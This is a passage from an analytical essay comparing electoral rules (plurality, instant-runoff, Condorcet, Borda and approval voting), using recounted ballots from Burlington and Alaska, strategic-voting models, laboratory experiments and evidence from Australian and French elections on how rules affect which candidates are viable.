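| Kiss | | 2,043 | 371 | 568 | 2,982 |
| Montroll | 1,332 | | 767 | 455 | 2,554 |

Montroll had the fewest first choices and was eliminated next. Kiss gained 1,332 of Montroll's votes and Wright gained 767, so Kiss won 4,314 to 4,064.

On the same ballots, Montroll beats Kiss by 4,067 to 3,477 and Wright by 4,597 to 3,668. The 4,067 votes against Kiss are Montroll's 2,554 first choices plus the 1,513 Wright supporters who ranked Montroll second. Montroll was therefore the Condorcet winner and would also have won under the Borda count, while plurality would have elected Wright.

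Wright was a spoiler under IRV, because without him Montroll would have faced Kiss and won. If 750 of Wright's supporters had moved Kiss up to first place, Wright would have been eliminated before Montroll, and Montroll would have beaten Kiss. Voting theorists call it a monotonicity failure when extra support makes a winner lose. Graham-Squire and McCune found that this could have happened to the IRV winner in three of their 182 elections.

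Many residents disliked the result, and Burlington repealed IRV in 2010. The city brought it back for council elections in 2021.

### Alaska, August 2022

Alaska first used IRV in a special election for its only US House seat. Two Republicans, Sarah Palin and Nick Begich, faced a Democrat, Mary Peltola. They were the only candidates on the final ballot apart from write-ins, and all three had substantial support.

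| First choice | Second: Peltola | Second: Palin | Second: Begich | No second | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peltola | | 4,647 | 47,407 | 23,733 | 75,787 |
| Palin | 3,659 | | 34,078 | 21,237 | 58,974 |
| Begich | 15,478 | 27,070 | | 11,262 | 53,810 |

Begich went out first, and Peltola then beat Palin by 91,265 to 86,044. Begich would have beaten Palin by 101,217 to 63,621 and Peltola by 87,888 to 79,446. (Graham-Squire and McCune's text gives Begich 93,052 votes against Peltola, but the ballots in their table add up to the lower figure. Begich wins either way.)

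Condorcet methods and all five versions of the Borda count elect Begich, while plurality and IRV both elect Peltola. Given the ballots voters cast in this election, moving from plurality to IRV did not change the winner, but counting the second choices of Peltola's and Palin's supporters would have.

Palin was the spoiler. If 5,400 voters who ranked Palin first and Begich second had stayed at home, Palin would have been eliminated first and Begich would have beaten Peltola. Those voters would have got their second choice instead of their third. Graham-Squire and McCune found no other such case.

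The same three candidates ran again in November, along with a fourth who received less than 2%. Palin again finished ahead of Begich. But Peltola had gained support, probably because turnout was higher, and was now the Condorcet winner as well as the IRV winner. The rules disagreed in August but agreed in November with nearly the same candidates, so having three serious candidates makes a disagreement possible but not necessarily likely.

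In both Burlington and Alaska, the Condorcet winner had about 29% of first choices among the last three candidates. That fits the earlier arithmetic, in which a third candidate can easily be the Condorcet winner with a quarter of first choices but almost never with 6%.

### How much incomplete ballots could change

Begich and Montroll each beat the IRV winner head-to-head, but with only about 46% to 47% of all the ballots in the tables above. The other voters either preferred the IRV winner or ranked neither of the two.

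McCune and Wilson deal with this problem by filling in ballots that rank only one candidate, in proportion to the fuller ballots. For Alaska, we can assume that the 21,237 people who ranked only Palin would have split between Begich and Peltola as Palin's other supporters did. About 90% of those other supporters preferred Begich, so he would beat Peltola with 57% of all ballots. The same calculation for Burlington gives Montroll 57% against Kiss.

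Voters who rank only one candidate may differ from those who rank two, and some may have no second preference. But for Peltola to have beaten Begich head-to-head, about 70% of the voters who ranked only Palin, a Republican, would have had to prefer Peltola, a Democrat, to Begich, the other Republican. In Burlington, 73% of the voters who ranked only Wright would have had to prefer Kiss to Montroll. Neither seems likely, so the voting rules probably did disagree in both elections.

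Short ballots can also leave an IRV winner without a majority of the first-round vote. In 95 of Graham-Squire and McCune's 182 elections, the winner's final total was less than half of that vote. This happened in 79% of elections where the ballot had too few places to rank every candidate, and in 35% of those where voters could have ranked everyone.

### Cycles in public elections, Scottish wards and online polls

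Under the random-ranking model, about a quarter of elections with five candidates have no Condorcet winner. Real elections rarely lack one. Todd and Volić (2026), in *BallotRank*, found a Condorcet winner in 536 of 538 American elections, all 328 Australian ones and 1,056 of 1,070 Scottish ones. The elections averaged between five and seven candidates.

Both American exceptions were cycles among three candidates with small margins. In the 2022 race for a seat on the Oakland school board, Mike Hutchinson beat Nick Resnick by 299 votes, Resnick beat Pecolia Manigo by 557, and Manigo beat Hutchinson by 46. Five candidates ran for the Ward 2 council seat in Minneapolis in 2021, but only three were in the cycle, with margins of 15, 73 and 225 votes. Each of those three beat both remaining candidates by more than 2,000 votes.

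The leading Condorcet methods seldom disagree even when there is a cycle. Todd and Volić found that Minimax, Ranked Pairs and the Schulze method chose the same candidate in all 16 American and Scottish elections without a Condorcet winner, apart from two ties.

The Scottish figures come from recounting local council elections for one winner, although most of these elections fill several seats. A party often nominates more than one candidate, and its supporters may rank them in different orders, so first choices are more scattered. Wellesley College's *Studying RCV methods with real election data* presents results for 1,128 Scottish elections, only 13 of which had a majority winner. Yet nearly all had a Condorcet winner, which is further evidence that cycles are rare even when no candidate has a majority of first choices.

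To make the Scottish ballots more like those in a single-seat election, Wellesley College also reduces each party to one candidate. Reasonable ways to do this include keeping the party's candidate with the most first choices, or keeping whichever of its candidates each voter ranked highest.

Calia and colleagues instead took 27 multi-seat elections from Scotland, Ireland and the United States and filled all the seats under each rule. They found that 88.8% of winners would have won a seat under every rule tested.

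Condorcet winners are much less common in online polls. Todd and Volić examined 22,309 polls from a free voting website, and only 73.6% had one. The polls with a Condorcet winner averaged nine options and 33 ballots. With so few ballots, a few votes can reverse or tie a head-to-head result, and a tie can prevent any option from being the Condorcet winner even without a cycle. The options also need not be candidates from familiar parties, so voters may have no common left–right order to guide their rankings. The polls are therefore poor evidence of how often a city's elections would contain cycles.

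### How many candidates a comparison needs

Each conflict between IRV and the Condorcet winner in Graham-Squire and McCune's collection comes from just three candidates, as does each of the two American cycles. In Burlington and Alaska, the Condorcet winner was third in first-choice votes, so finding either disagreement requires comparing the top three candidates rather than only the top two.

Candidates who place low in first choices must rarely win. The IRV winner led in first choices in about 95% of Olson's files and 93% of Calia and colleagues' elections, so at most 5% to 7% of winners could have started outside the top two, and even fewer outside the top three. For Condorcet winners in Calia and colleagues' collection, the limit is 7.3%. The actual shares will be lower, because many of the candidates who overtook the leader will have started second.

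Another test is to cut the field to the four candidates with the most first choices and see whether the winner changes. In an American IRV election with five candidates, the cut can't change the result, because it removes the candidate IRV would have removed first. With six or more candidates, removing everyone below fourth place at once could change the order in which the remaining candidates are eliminated.

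Graham-Squire and McCune's search for spoilers covers most of these cases. If the IRV winner starts in the top four, then a cut to four removes only losing candidates, and they found only three elections in which removing losers would change the winner. A cut to four would not have changed any of the three:

- In Alaska, there were only three candidates besides write-ins.
- In Minneapolis, it would have removed one of the two candidates who were already far behind.
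- In Burlington, it would have removed a Green candidate and the write-ins, who had 72 first choices between them.

The search could have missed a few cases. Very crowded races, such as Minneapolis's 2013 mayoral election with 35 candidates, had too many groups of losers to test them all. Cutting the field to four would also eliminate a winner who started fifth or lower. But the evidence suggests that comparing three candidates captures most disagreements between rules in American elections, and that a fifth candidate seldom matters.

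Scotland is again different. Wellesley College reports that in many Scottish elections, cutting the field to four candidates would change the winner, and attributes this to parties running several candidates. If a party's support is split among three people, its strongest candidate may start outside the top four.

### Four names or nine in the 2016 presidential race

Igersheim and colleagues directly tested the effect of a longer candidate list in a survey of Americans. They randomly assigned one group the four main candidates on the November 2016 ballot and another group nine names, including Bernie Sanders and Ted Cruz, who had lost in the primaries.

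| Candidate | Plurality, 4 names | Plurality, 9 names | Approval, 4 names | Approval, 9 names | Average score, 4 names | Average score, 9 names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinton | 47.7% | 31.4% | 50.1% | 39.8% | 2.33 | 2.32 |
| Trump | 40.5% | 27.8% | 42.0% | 33.7% | 1.89 | 2.00 |
| Sanders | | 20.0% | | 39.3% | | 2.72 |
| Cruz | | 9.7% | | 21.5% | | 1.93 |

With four candidates, Hillary Clinton came first under plurality, approval and score voting. With nine, Clinton still won under plurality and IRV, but Sanders clearly won under score voting. Under approval voting, Clinton led Sanders by half a percentage point, well within the margin of error.

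Adding five candidates increased N from about 2.5 to 4.4, but the disagreement between voting rules came from just one of them, Sanders. He was a serious third contender, while most of the others had little support under any rule. The survey therefore fits the argument about small fields, since the rules agreed when only two candidates were strong and disagreed when there was a strong third.

It also shows how much can depend on earlier stages of an election. The four-name list was short partly because the primaries had already eliminated Sanders. A recount of November ballots alone would have suggested that the voting rule didn't matter.

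Average scores changed the least of the three measures. Clinton's average score barely moved, although her plurality share fell by 16 points and her approval share by 10. Voters seem to have scored each candidate largely independently of who else was on the list.

When participants honestly rated the candidates, Sanders came first by both average rating and head-to-head comparisons, but on the ranked ballots a slight majority put Clinton above Sanders. Rankings don't record how strongly voters felt, so a winner who looks secure in a recount of ranked ballots may not be the candidate voters would rate highest.

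The same limitation applies to Alaska. If every voter had approved only one candidate, Peltola would have won. If 27% of those who ranked Begich second had also approved him, and nobody else had approved a second candidate, Begich would have won.

The survey has its own weaknesses. The Center for Election Science, which promotes approval voting, designed it. Sanders had also been out of the race for months, so opponents had little reason to keep attacking him, and his scores might have been lower in an actual nine-way campaign.

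### Few disagreements, but many spoilers under plurality

Researchers at the Institute for Mathematics and Democracy concluded that IRV and Condorcet methods almost always agree, but they strongly criticise plurality. In a December 2025 article, Volić, Schultz and McCune reported that plurality produced spoilers up to 15 times as often as IRV and was 50% more likely to elect an extreme candidate. Their evidence combined the 2,000 political elections with 60 million simulated ones. They also reported that IRV passes over the Condorcet winner, as it did in Alaska, in fewer than 1% of elections.

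The rates above show why these findings are consistent. Whenever the plurality winner isn't the Condorcet winner, removing everyone except those two changes the result. By Graham-Squire and McCune's definition, plurality therefore has spoilers in at least 7% of all elections and about 16% of those without a first-round majority. IRV has them in 1.6% of elections without a first-round majority. Most elections have no spoiler under either rule.

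The article also claims that IRV picked "strong" candidates, who combine many first choices with broad support, up to 18 times as often as plurality did. This is hard to reconcile with the recounts. If the two rules elect the same person in 93% of ordinary elections, the figure can't hold across those elections unless strong winners are very rare under both rules. It may come from a narrower set of elections or from some of the simulations.

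The apparent benefit of replacing plurality depends on which elections we count. In about seven of every 100 American elections with ranked ballots, plurality would have elected a different winner than IRV. That is a small gain for any one election, but it would change about seven members of a legislature with 100 single-member districts. Among contested races alone, the rate rises to roughly one in seven. The choice between IRV and a Condorcet method matters far less on either measure, since it changes the winner in only about one in 100 contested races.

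All of these rates come from an unusual set of places. Of Graham-Squire and McCune's 182 elections, 120 were in Minneapolis, New York, Oakland or San Francisco. New York's were all from 2021, and most were party primaries. Primaries often have more serious candidates than general elections do, so the rates could be too high for an ordinary general election.

The plurality results also depend on the assumption that people allowed only one vote would have cast it for the candidate they ranked first. Under plurality, some of Palin's supporters might have voted for Begich instead, and one of the two Republicans might not have run.

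## How strategic voting and the rule itself change who is viable

A recount keeps the candidates and the ballots fixed, but a different voting rule could change both. This matters most for a compromise candidate whom few people like best but almost everyone would accept. Suppose 100 voters have these preferences:

- 47 rank L>C>R
- 45 rank R>C>L
- 6 rank C>R>L
- 2 rank C>L>R

C is the first choice of only 8% of voters but beats L 53–47 and R 55–45. Under plurality, C has no chance. The effective number of candidates (N) is 2.33, C has less than a fifth as many votes as the second-place candidate, and any observer would count two viable candidates. IRV eliminates C first, and R then beats L 51–49. With the same rankings, every Condorcet method elects C, and so does the Borda count, by 108 points to 96 for each rival.

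So C is hopeless under two of these rules and the likely winner under the others. If C is hopeless because of plurality, then counting viable candidates in plurality elections can't show that the choice of rule hardly matters. The count may even leave C out, because someone who expects 8% of the vote may not run. In that case, no ballot records that 92 of these 100 voters would have ranked C second.

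Candidates like C are probably uncommon, because they have so few first choices that they need nearly all of both rivals' supporters to rank them second. But we can't tell how uncommon they are from elections in which such people have no reason to run.

### Three outcomes from the same preferences

Expectations can also decide who is viable. Weber's *Approval Voting* describes an example that Roger Myerson and Weber published in 1993, in which a majority is divided between two similar candidates, A and B:

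| Share of voters | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| 30% | 9 | 10 | 0 |
| 40% | 0 | 0 | 10 |

A and B would each beat C by 60% to 40% head to head, so C is the Condorcet loser. As in Palfrey's model, voters act on their beliefs about which two candidates are most likely to tie for first, and in equilibrium the vote totals must be consistent with those beliefs. For example, if A and C finish first and second, voters must have thought a tie between A and C was much more likely than any other.

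Plurality has three equilibria here. In one, everyone expects a race between A and C, so B's supporters vote for A. A wins by 60% to 40%, and B gets no votes, which confirms the expectation. Another is the same with A and B swapped.

In the third, everyone votes for their favourite and C wins with 40%, while A and B get 30% each. The majority knows that C is ahead, but A and B seem equally likely to catch up. A supporter of A gains 10 by breaking an A–C tie and 9 by breaking a B–C tie, so if the two ties are equally likely, this voter stays with A. B's supporters stay with B for the same reason.

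This third equilibrium is fragile, as Fey argued about three-candidate equilibria in general. A's supporters would switch to B once a B–C tie was about 11% more likely than an A–C tie. But until a poll or some other event puts A or B ahead of the other, majority voters don't know which of the two to abandon. Weber thinks this equilibrium corresponds to elections such as New York's 1970 Senate race, in which two liberal candidates split the vote.

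### The same voters under approval and Borda

Under approval voting, A's supporters always mark A and only have to decide whether to mark B too. They gain 9 if marking B elects B instead of C, and lose 1 if it elects B instead of A. They should therefore mark both unless an A–B tie is more than nine times as likely as a B–C tie.

This rules out an equilibrium in which C is the only likely winner. If C were clearly ahead, almost any close race for first would involve C, so the whole majority would mark both A and B. A and B would then each lead C, 60% to 40%.

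Approval voting still has three equilibria. In the first, A wins with 60%, C has 40% and B has 30%. B's supporters also mark A, to stop C. A's supporters don't mark B, because if B were in a close race, it would more likely be against A, the leader, than against C. The second equilibrium is the same with A and B swapped. In the third, a third of the majority mark both A and B, and all three candidates have about 40%. An A–B tie is then exactly nine times as likely as an A–C tie or a B–C tie, so majority voters are indifferent between marking one name and marking two.

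Under the Borda count, every equilibrium is of this last kind, with all three candidates about level. A supporter of A who has given A two points must decide who gets the remaining one. Moving it from C to B loses the voter 1 in an A–B race but gains 10 in an A–C race. It also gains 18 in a B–C race, which is twice 9 because the move changes that margin by two points. The gains total 28, so this voter is indifferent when an A–B tie is 28 times as likely as each of the others.

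If everyone ranked honestly and C's supporters split their second places evenly, A and B would have 110 points each for every 100 voters and C would have 80. The contest would then be between A and B, and each side's supporters could gain by ranking the other's candidate last and C second. C's total rises as more of them do this, and the three totals are level at 100 when a third of the majority rank C second, although they value C at zero.

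| Rule and expectation | A | B | C | Likely winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality, majority unites on A | 60 | 0 | 40 | A |
| Plurality, majority splits | 30 | 30 | 40 | C |
| Approval, majority favours A | 60 | 30 | 40 | A |
| Approval, all level | 40 | 40 | 40 | Any of the three |
| Borda, all level | 100 | 100 | 100 | Any of the three |

The preferences are the same in every row, but B can range from a possible winner to a candidate with no votes. Under the Borda count, strategic voting makes C viable, although C would finish last if everyone ranked honestly. A ballot that lets voters express more can therefore add a viable candidate whom most voters dislike.

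### The compromise candidate under approval voting

The same reasoning applies to C, the candidate with 8% of first choices. Suppose voters expect L and R to lead, with R slightly ahead. If C got into a close race, it would most likely be against R, so L's supporters should mark C as well as L. C would then have 55 votes. If voters expect L to be ahead, R's supporters should mark C, who would then have 53. Either way, the expectation that C can't win leads people to vote in a way that puts C in first place.

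One outcome does sustain itself, with C at 53, L at 47 and R at 45. R's supporters mark C to stop L, while L's supporters, who now see C as the main rival, mark only L. There are still just two front-runners, but one of them is C, who had no chance under plurality. A change of rule can thus change which candidates are viable without changing how many there are.

This result depends on voters thinking carefully about races they consider unlikely. Many real voters mark only one name out of habit or because they don't want to help a rival. If only a quarter of L's and R's supporters marked C, C would get 31 votes and finish third.

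*Voter coordination in elections* (Durand, Macé and Núñez, 2023) considers large three-candidate elections with any mix of preferences. It compares approval voting with plurality and with anti-plurality, under which each voter must support two of the three candidates. Under plurality, any two candidates can end up with all the votes, so an equilibrium exists but almost any candidate might win. Anti-plurality generally has no equilibrium, because whatever voters expect, some would want to change their votes. Under approval voting, at least one equilibrium elects the Condorcet winner if there is one.

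Approval voting can also have equilibria in which the Condorcet winner loses. To see how much these equilibria matter, Durand and colleagues simulated campaigns in which some voters revise their ballots after each poll, based on that poll and earlier ones. Condorcet winners almost always won under approval voting but often lost under the other two rules. Approval voting still elected them more often when a fixed share of voters ignored the polls and voted expressively.

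These simulations exclude IRV and take the three candidates as given. Durand and colleagues justify using three partly by arguing that barriers to entry keep others from running. If the voting rule affects those barriers, the simulations leave out part of the rule's effect.

The rule may also affect which positions candidates take. Under plurality, two candidates at opposite extremes can keep their positions if everyone regards them as the only contenders. Voters think a vote for a moderate would be wasted, and an extremist who moves towards the centre risks losing supporters. Myerson and Weber proved that under approval voting, when candidates choose their positions strategically along a single left–right line, the likely winner takes the median voter's position. Their result covers any number of candidates, while an earlier one by Cox covered three.

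### Divided majorities in the laboratory

In a 1993 experiment, Robert Forsythe and colleagues ran elections with a divided majority and told participants how preferences were distributed. Without polls or earlier elections to guide them, plurality voters often elected the Condorcet loser. Polls and shared experience helped the majority unite, usually by reducing the contest to two candidates. In a 1996 follow-up, the majority found it easier to coordinate under approval voting.

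In *Divided Majority and Information Aggregation*, Bouton, Castanheira and Llorente-Saguer (2012) added uncertainty about which majority candidate was better. They ran 18 sessions at the University of Bonn, each with 24 people who played in fixed groups of 12 for 100 rounds. In each round, a computer secretly chose a red or a blue jar, and each player saw one ball drawn from it. In the basic version, two thirds of the balls matched the jar's colour.

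The players then voted for red, blue or gray, and the computer cast either 7 or 9 votes for gray. Everyone in the group earned 200 cents if the winning colour matched the jar, 110 if red or blue won but didn't match, and 20 if gray won. Voting for the colour of one's own ball helped the group identify the jar, but could split the vote between red and blue and let gray win.

| Gray votes | Rule | Average payoff, rounds 1–50 | Average payoff, rounds 51–100 |
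|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Plurality | 137 | 139 |
| 7 | Approval | 167 | 184 |
| 9 | Plurality | 101 | 148 |
| 9 | Approval | 147 | 169 |

With 7 gray votes under plurality, all six groups kept voting by the colour of their ball. Uniting on one colour would have earned an average of 155 cents, hardly more than the 153 the theory predicts for voting by the ball. With 9 gray votes, voting by the ball earns only about 70 cents, and all six groups eventually united on one colour, four on red and two on blue.

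The groups needed between 21 and 83 rounds before their colour got enough votes every time, and gray still won about a tenth of the later rounds. But in five of the six groups, that colour had been the first to receive more than six votes, which happened in the first or second round. The other colour gradually lost its votes over the rest of the experiment, although the computer kept choosing its jar half the time.

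Under approval voting, players could mark both red and blue. In the second half, they did so 24% of the time with 7 gray votes and 52% of the time with 9. Both colours remained possible winners, and the group could still elect the right one. Players also made fewer strategic mistakes than under plurality, despite having more ways to vote. Some players almost always marked both colours and others almost always marked one. Theory had not predicted this split, but it worked well.

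The experiment illustrates the objection, because the players and their interests were the same under both rules, but plurality made one good option hopeless. However, the setup suited approval voting in one important respect. All 12 players wanted the same colour to win and disagreed only because they had seen different balls. Supporters of rival candidates in real elections want different people to win, so they have more reason not to approve a second candidate. The players also had 100 attempts at the same election, which real electorates don't get.

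Runoffs made less difference. Bouton, Gallego and colleagues (2019), in *Runoff Elections in the Laboratory*, compared runoffs with plurality, again with a divided majority. In theory, a runoff should let people vote for their favourite in the first round, but participants still united on a leading candidate. Bouton, Gallego and colleagues found no significant difference in who won or in how well participants did, except that runoffs often required a second vote. They think the urge to coordinate under runoffs was partly irrational.

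### Who runs after a city adopts IRV

Laboratory experiments can't show whether a new rule attracts more candidates, because the experimenters choose the candidates. Colner (2022), in *Running Towards Rankings*, studied this question using results from more than 6,000 local elections in 273 American cities between 1995 and 2022. Colner compared how the number of candidates changed in cities that adopted IRV and in broadly similar cities that didn't. This removes the effects of lasting differences between the cities and of trends that affected all of them.

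According to New America's research summary *The Short-Term Impact of Ranked-Choice Voting on Candidate Entry and Descriptive Representation*, IRV added about 2.5 candidates to the average race for mayor and 0.75 to the average council race, but the increase was statistically clear only in the first election under IRV. Colner suggests that the rule's novelty attracted candidates, some of whom overestimated their chances, and that the effect faded as local politicians learned how the rule worked.

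Colner also tested whether the new candidates were competitive. The number of candidates who got more than 5% of the vote rose, but the number who got at least 70% as many votes as the winner did not. If the winner got 40% of the vote, for example, a candidate would need 28% to meet the stricter threshold.

The strict test would not count a compromise candidate with 8% of first choices, but IRV would eliminate that candidate early anyway. The test would count stronger compromise candidates, such as Andy Montroll in Burlington and Nick Begich in Alaska, the Condorcet winners who lost under IRV. So if IRV regularly attracted candidates that strong, Colner's method should have detected some sign of it.

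However, the comparison may understate the effect of replacing plurality. Several of the cities, including San Francisco and Minneapolis, already had two-round elections, which can support more serious candidates than plurality can. IRV is also arguably a poor test of the objection in general. A candidate with broad appeal but few first choices has only slightly more reason to run under IRV than under plurality, but much more reason to run under a Condorcet method.

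Simpler comparisons suggest larger effects. New America's *Candidates and Campaigns* reports David Kimball and Joseph Anthony's observation that the number of council candidates in Minneapolis almost doubled between 2005 and 2013. The 2013 election was the city's second under IRV, so the increase lasted beyond the first. But without similar cities for comparison, we can't tell how much of the increase IRV caused.

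Races also became closer in two places that adopted IRV. *Simpler Than You Think* (2026) reports that the average winning margin fell by 9.2 percentage points in New York City's primaries between 2017 and 2021, and by 11.4 points in Alaska's statewide elections between 2020 and 2024. Other things changed at the same time: term limits left many New York council seats open in 2021, and Alaska replaced its party primaries with a single primary that sends four candidates to the general election. The margins before and after IRV also aren't fully comparable, because an IRV margin depends on the order of elimination as well as the gap between the last two candidates.

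Some apparent effects of IRV in American cities may come from holding elections on the same day as national ones, when more people vote. The University of Chicago Center for Effective Government lists this as an open question.

### A century of IRV in Australia

IRV doesn't reliably produce parliaments with many strong parties. Australia introduced it for its House of Representatives in 1918, so voters and parties have had more than a century to adapt. Labor or the main conservative parties have led every government since. In 2025, Labor and the Liberal–National Coalition won 137 of the 150 seats. The other 13 were about 9% of the House, almost exactly the share of seats that parties other than the top two won in Canada's plurality election the same year.

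The voting rule has more effect in individual seats. In Brisbane in 2022, the Liberal National candidate led with 38% of first choices, while Labor and the Greens had 27% each. The Greens candidate started a few votes behind Labor, overtook it on transfers from smaller candidates, and won the seat. IRV let Labor and Green supporters vote for their favourites and still combine their votes through transfers. Under plurality, they would have had to guess which candidate to unite behind, much like the majority in Myerson and Weber's example.

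In Australia, the combined first-choice share of Labor and the Coalition fell from about 96% in 1975 to 66% in 2025, under the same voting rule. Because party support can change this much for other reasons, a few years of rising or falling candidate numbers in an American city are, by themselves, weak evidence of a voting rule's effect.

### Approval voting in Fargo and St. Louis

Public elections by approval voting are much rarer. Fargo, North Dakota, adopted it in 2018 and first used it in June 2020. Durand and colleagues note that 68% of voters in St. Louis approved a similar change in November 2020. The city uses approval voting only in its primary, which sends two candidates to a second election.

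Elections in the two cities don't show that approval voting enlarges the field. Four people ran for mayor of St. Louis in 2021, when approval voting was first used there, and four ran in 2025. In 2017, under plurality, seven people ran for the Democratic nomination alone. The 2021 primary had three serious candidates, with approval from 57%, 46% and 39% of voters. In 2025, Cara Spencer had 68%, incumbent Tishaura Jones had 33%, and nobody else had more than about 25%. The reform also abolished party primaries for city offices, so we can't attribute the smaller field to approval voting.

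Under approval voting, Lewis Reed came third in 2021 with 39%, far more than a third-placed candidate usually gets when each voter can choose only one candidate. A result like that could encourage the candidate to run again or persuade donors to take them seriously, but two elections are too few to tell whether this happens.

Fargo won't provide much more evidence, because North Dakota's governor signed a law in April 2025 banning approval and ranked-choice voting throughout the state. A previous governor had vetoed a similar bill two years earlier. Missouri's voters amended their constitution in November 2024 to ban ranked-choice voting and limit people to one vote for each office, but an exemption covers St. Louis, which used approval voting again in March 2025.

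### When a third candidate reaches a French runoff

In French parliamentary elections, and since 2011 in most local ones, a third candidate can enter the second round by winning votes from at least 12.5% of registered citizens in the first. Pons and Tricaud (2018), in *Expressive Voting and Its Cost*, used this threshold to measure how a third candidate affects a plurality election. Using data on 7,257 races from 1978 to 2015, they compared races in which the third candidate had just reached the threshold with races in which the third candidate had just missed it.

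At the average turnout, these third candidates needed about 22% of the votes cast to reach 12.5% of registered citizens. In an earlier draft, Pons and Tricaud (2017) reported that about half of those who qualified withdrew. Those who stayed averaged 25.6% of the second-round vote, compared with 33.2% for the candidate who had placed second in the first round and 41.2% for the one who had placed first.

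A third candidate's presence raised the share of registered citizens who voted for any candidate by 7.8 percentage points and cut the share who voted for one of the top two by 6.9 points. So roughly half of the third candidate's votes came from people who would otherwise have stayed home or cast a blank or spoiled ballot, and the rest came from people who would have voted for one of the top two.

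When a third candidate ran, the candidate closest to them in ideology lost the most votes and sometimes lost the election as a result. Pons and Tricaud studied races where the third candidate stood to the left or right of both leaders and came from a political camp with less first-round support than either leader's. The third candidate's presence reduced the closer leader's chance of winning by 19.2 percentage points, from about 66% to 46%. So the third candidate changed the winner in about a fifth of these races, and the likely Condorcet winner was usually the one who lost.

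That figure is uncertain, with a margin of error from about 2 to 37 points, and other versions of the calculation gave estimates between 10 and 21. But it is well established that the top two lose votes, and the loss didn't shrink when the third candidate had almost no chance. It was also just as large in close races and in places with more news coverage. Pons and Tricaud conclude that many people knowingly vote expressively.

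This evidence shows that a candidate who isn't viable can still have a large effect under plurality, so counting only viable candidates understates how much the choice of rule matters. But it also weakens the idea that plurality hides most of a third candidate's support. If so many people stay with a hopeless candidate a week after seeing the first-round results, then a third candidate's plurality vote is often a fair measure of first choices, though it doesn't measure second choices.

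The total effect on French elections was small because only 453 of the 7,257 races had three candidates in the second round. Even if the winner had changed in a fifth of those races, that would be about 90 races, or just over 1% of the total. Agreements between parties did much to keep the number of three-candidate races low. They usually led to a withdrawal when the third candidate came from the same side as one of the leaders, but the third usually stayed when all three came from different sides.

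In *Expressive voting and its costs*, Pons, Tricaud and McIntyre (2019) recommend more such agreements, including before the first round. In the 2002 presidential election, 16 candidates ran and several of them divided the left. The far-right Jean-Marie Le Pen took 16.9% of the vote and reached the runoff instead of the Socialist Lionel Jospin. A withdrawal between rounds would have come too late to help Jospin, who had already been eliminated.

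Placing higher in the first round can make a candidate more viable than a rival with almost the same support. Granzier, Pons and Tricaud compared French candidates who had nearly equal first-round votes but ranked differently. Those who came first were more likely than those who came second to stay in the race and win, and the advantage of second place over third was larger. Party agreements, coordination by voters and a wish to back the winner all contributed. The pattern also appeared across 19 other countries.

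### How much recounts could miss

The objection combines two claims that need different evidence. The first is that better rules would produce more viable candidates, and the evidence for it is weak. Runoffs raised the effective number of candidates by less than 0.5 in Brazil and added about one candidate to the ballot in Italy. IRV in American cities added mostly weak candidates, and only for a time. Myerson and Weber's example has only three candidates, so it can't show whether any rule would make more than three viable.

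The other claim is that a different rule would make different people viable, and there is much less evidence for it. Plurality and IRV elected the same candidate in about 93% of recounted elections, and IRV and Condorcet methods did so even more often. But almost all the candidates in those recounts had decided to run under IRV or a similar system. A centrist who expected to be eliminated early might have stayed out, and a recount can't include someone who wasn't on the ballot.

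Even a modest effect of this kind could be larger than the differences measured in the recounts. Suppose one election in ten lacks a compromise candidate who would run and win under a Condorcet method. Choosing that method over IRV would then change the winner in at least 10% of elections, compared with fewer than 1% in the recounts. Nobody has measured the real figure, because very few public elections have used a Condorcet method or approval voting.

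There are reasons to expect a figure much lower than one in ten. Colner argues that IRV takes effect too late to change who runs, because local parties and donors have usually recruited some candidates and discouraged others long before anyone thinks about how the ballots will be counted. The same should be partly true of other rules. A centrist also has to win over many voters who are used to naming one candidate, and needs money and attention from donors who may prefer someone with more committed supporters.

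But these obstacles reflect expectations that parties and donors formed under the present rules. Once one or two compromise candidates had won under a new rule, recruiters would have a reason to look for more. Most American reforms have been in place for only one or two election cycles, which may be too little time for that to happen.
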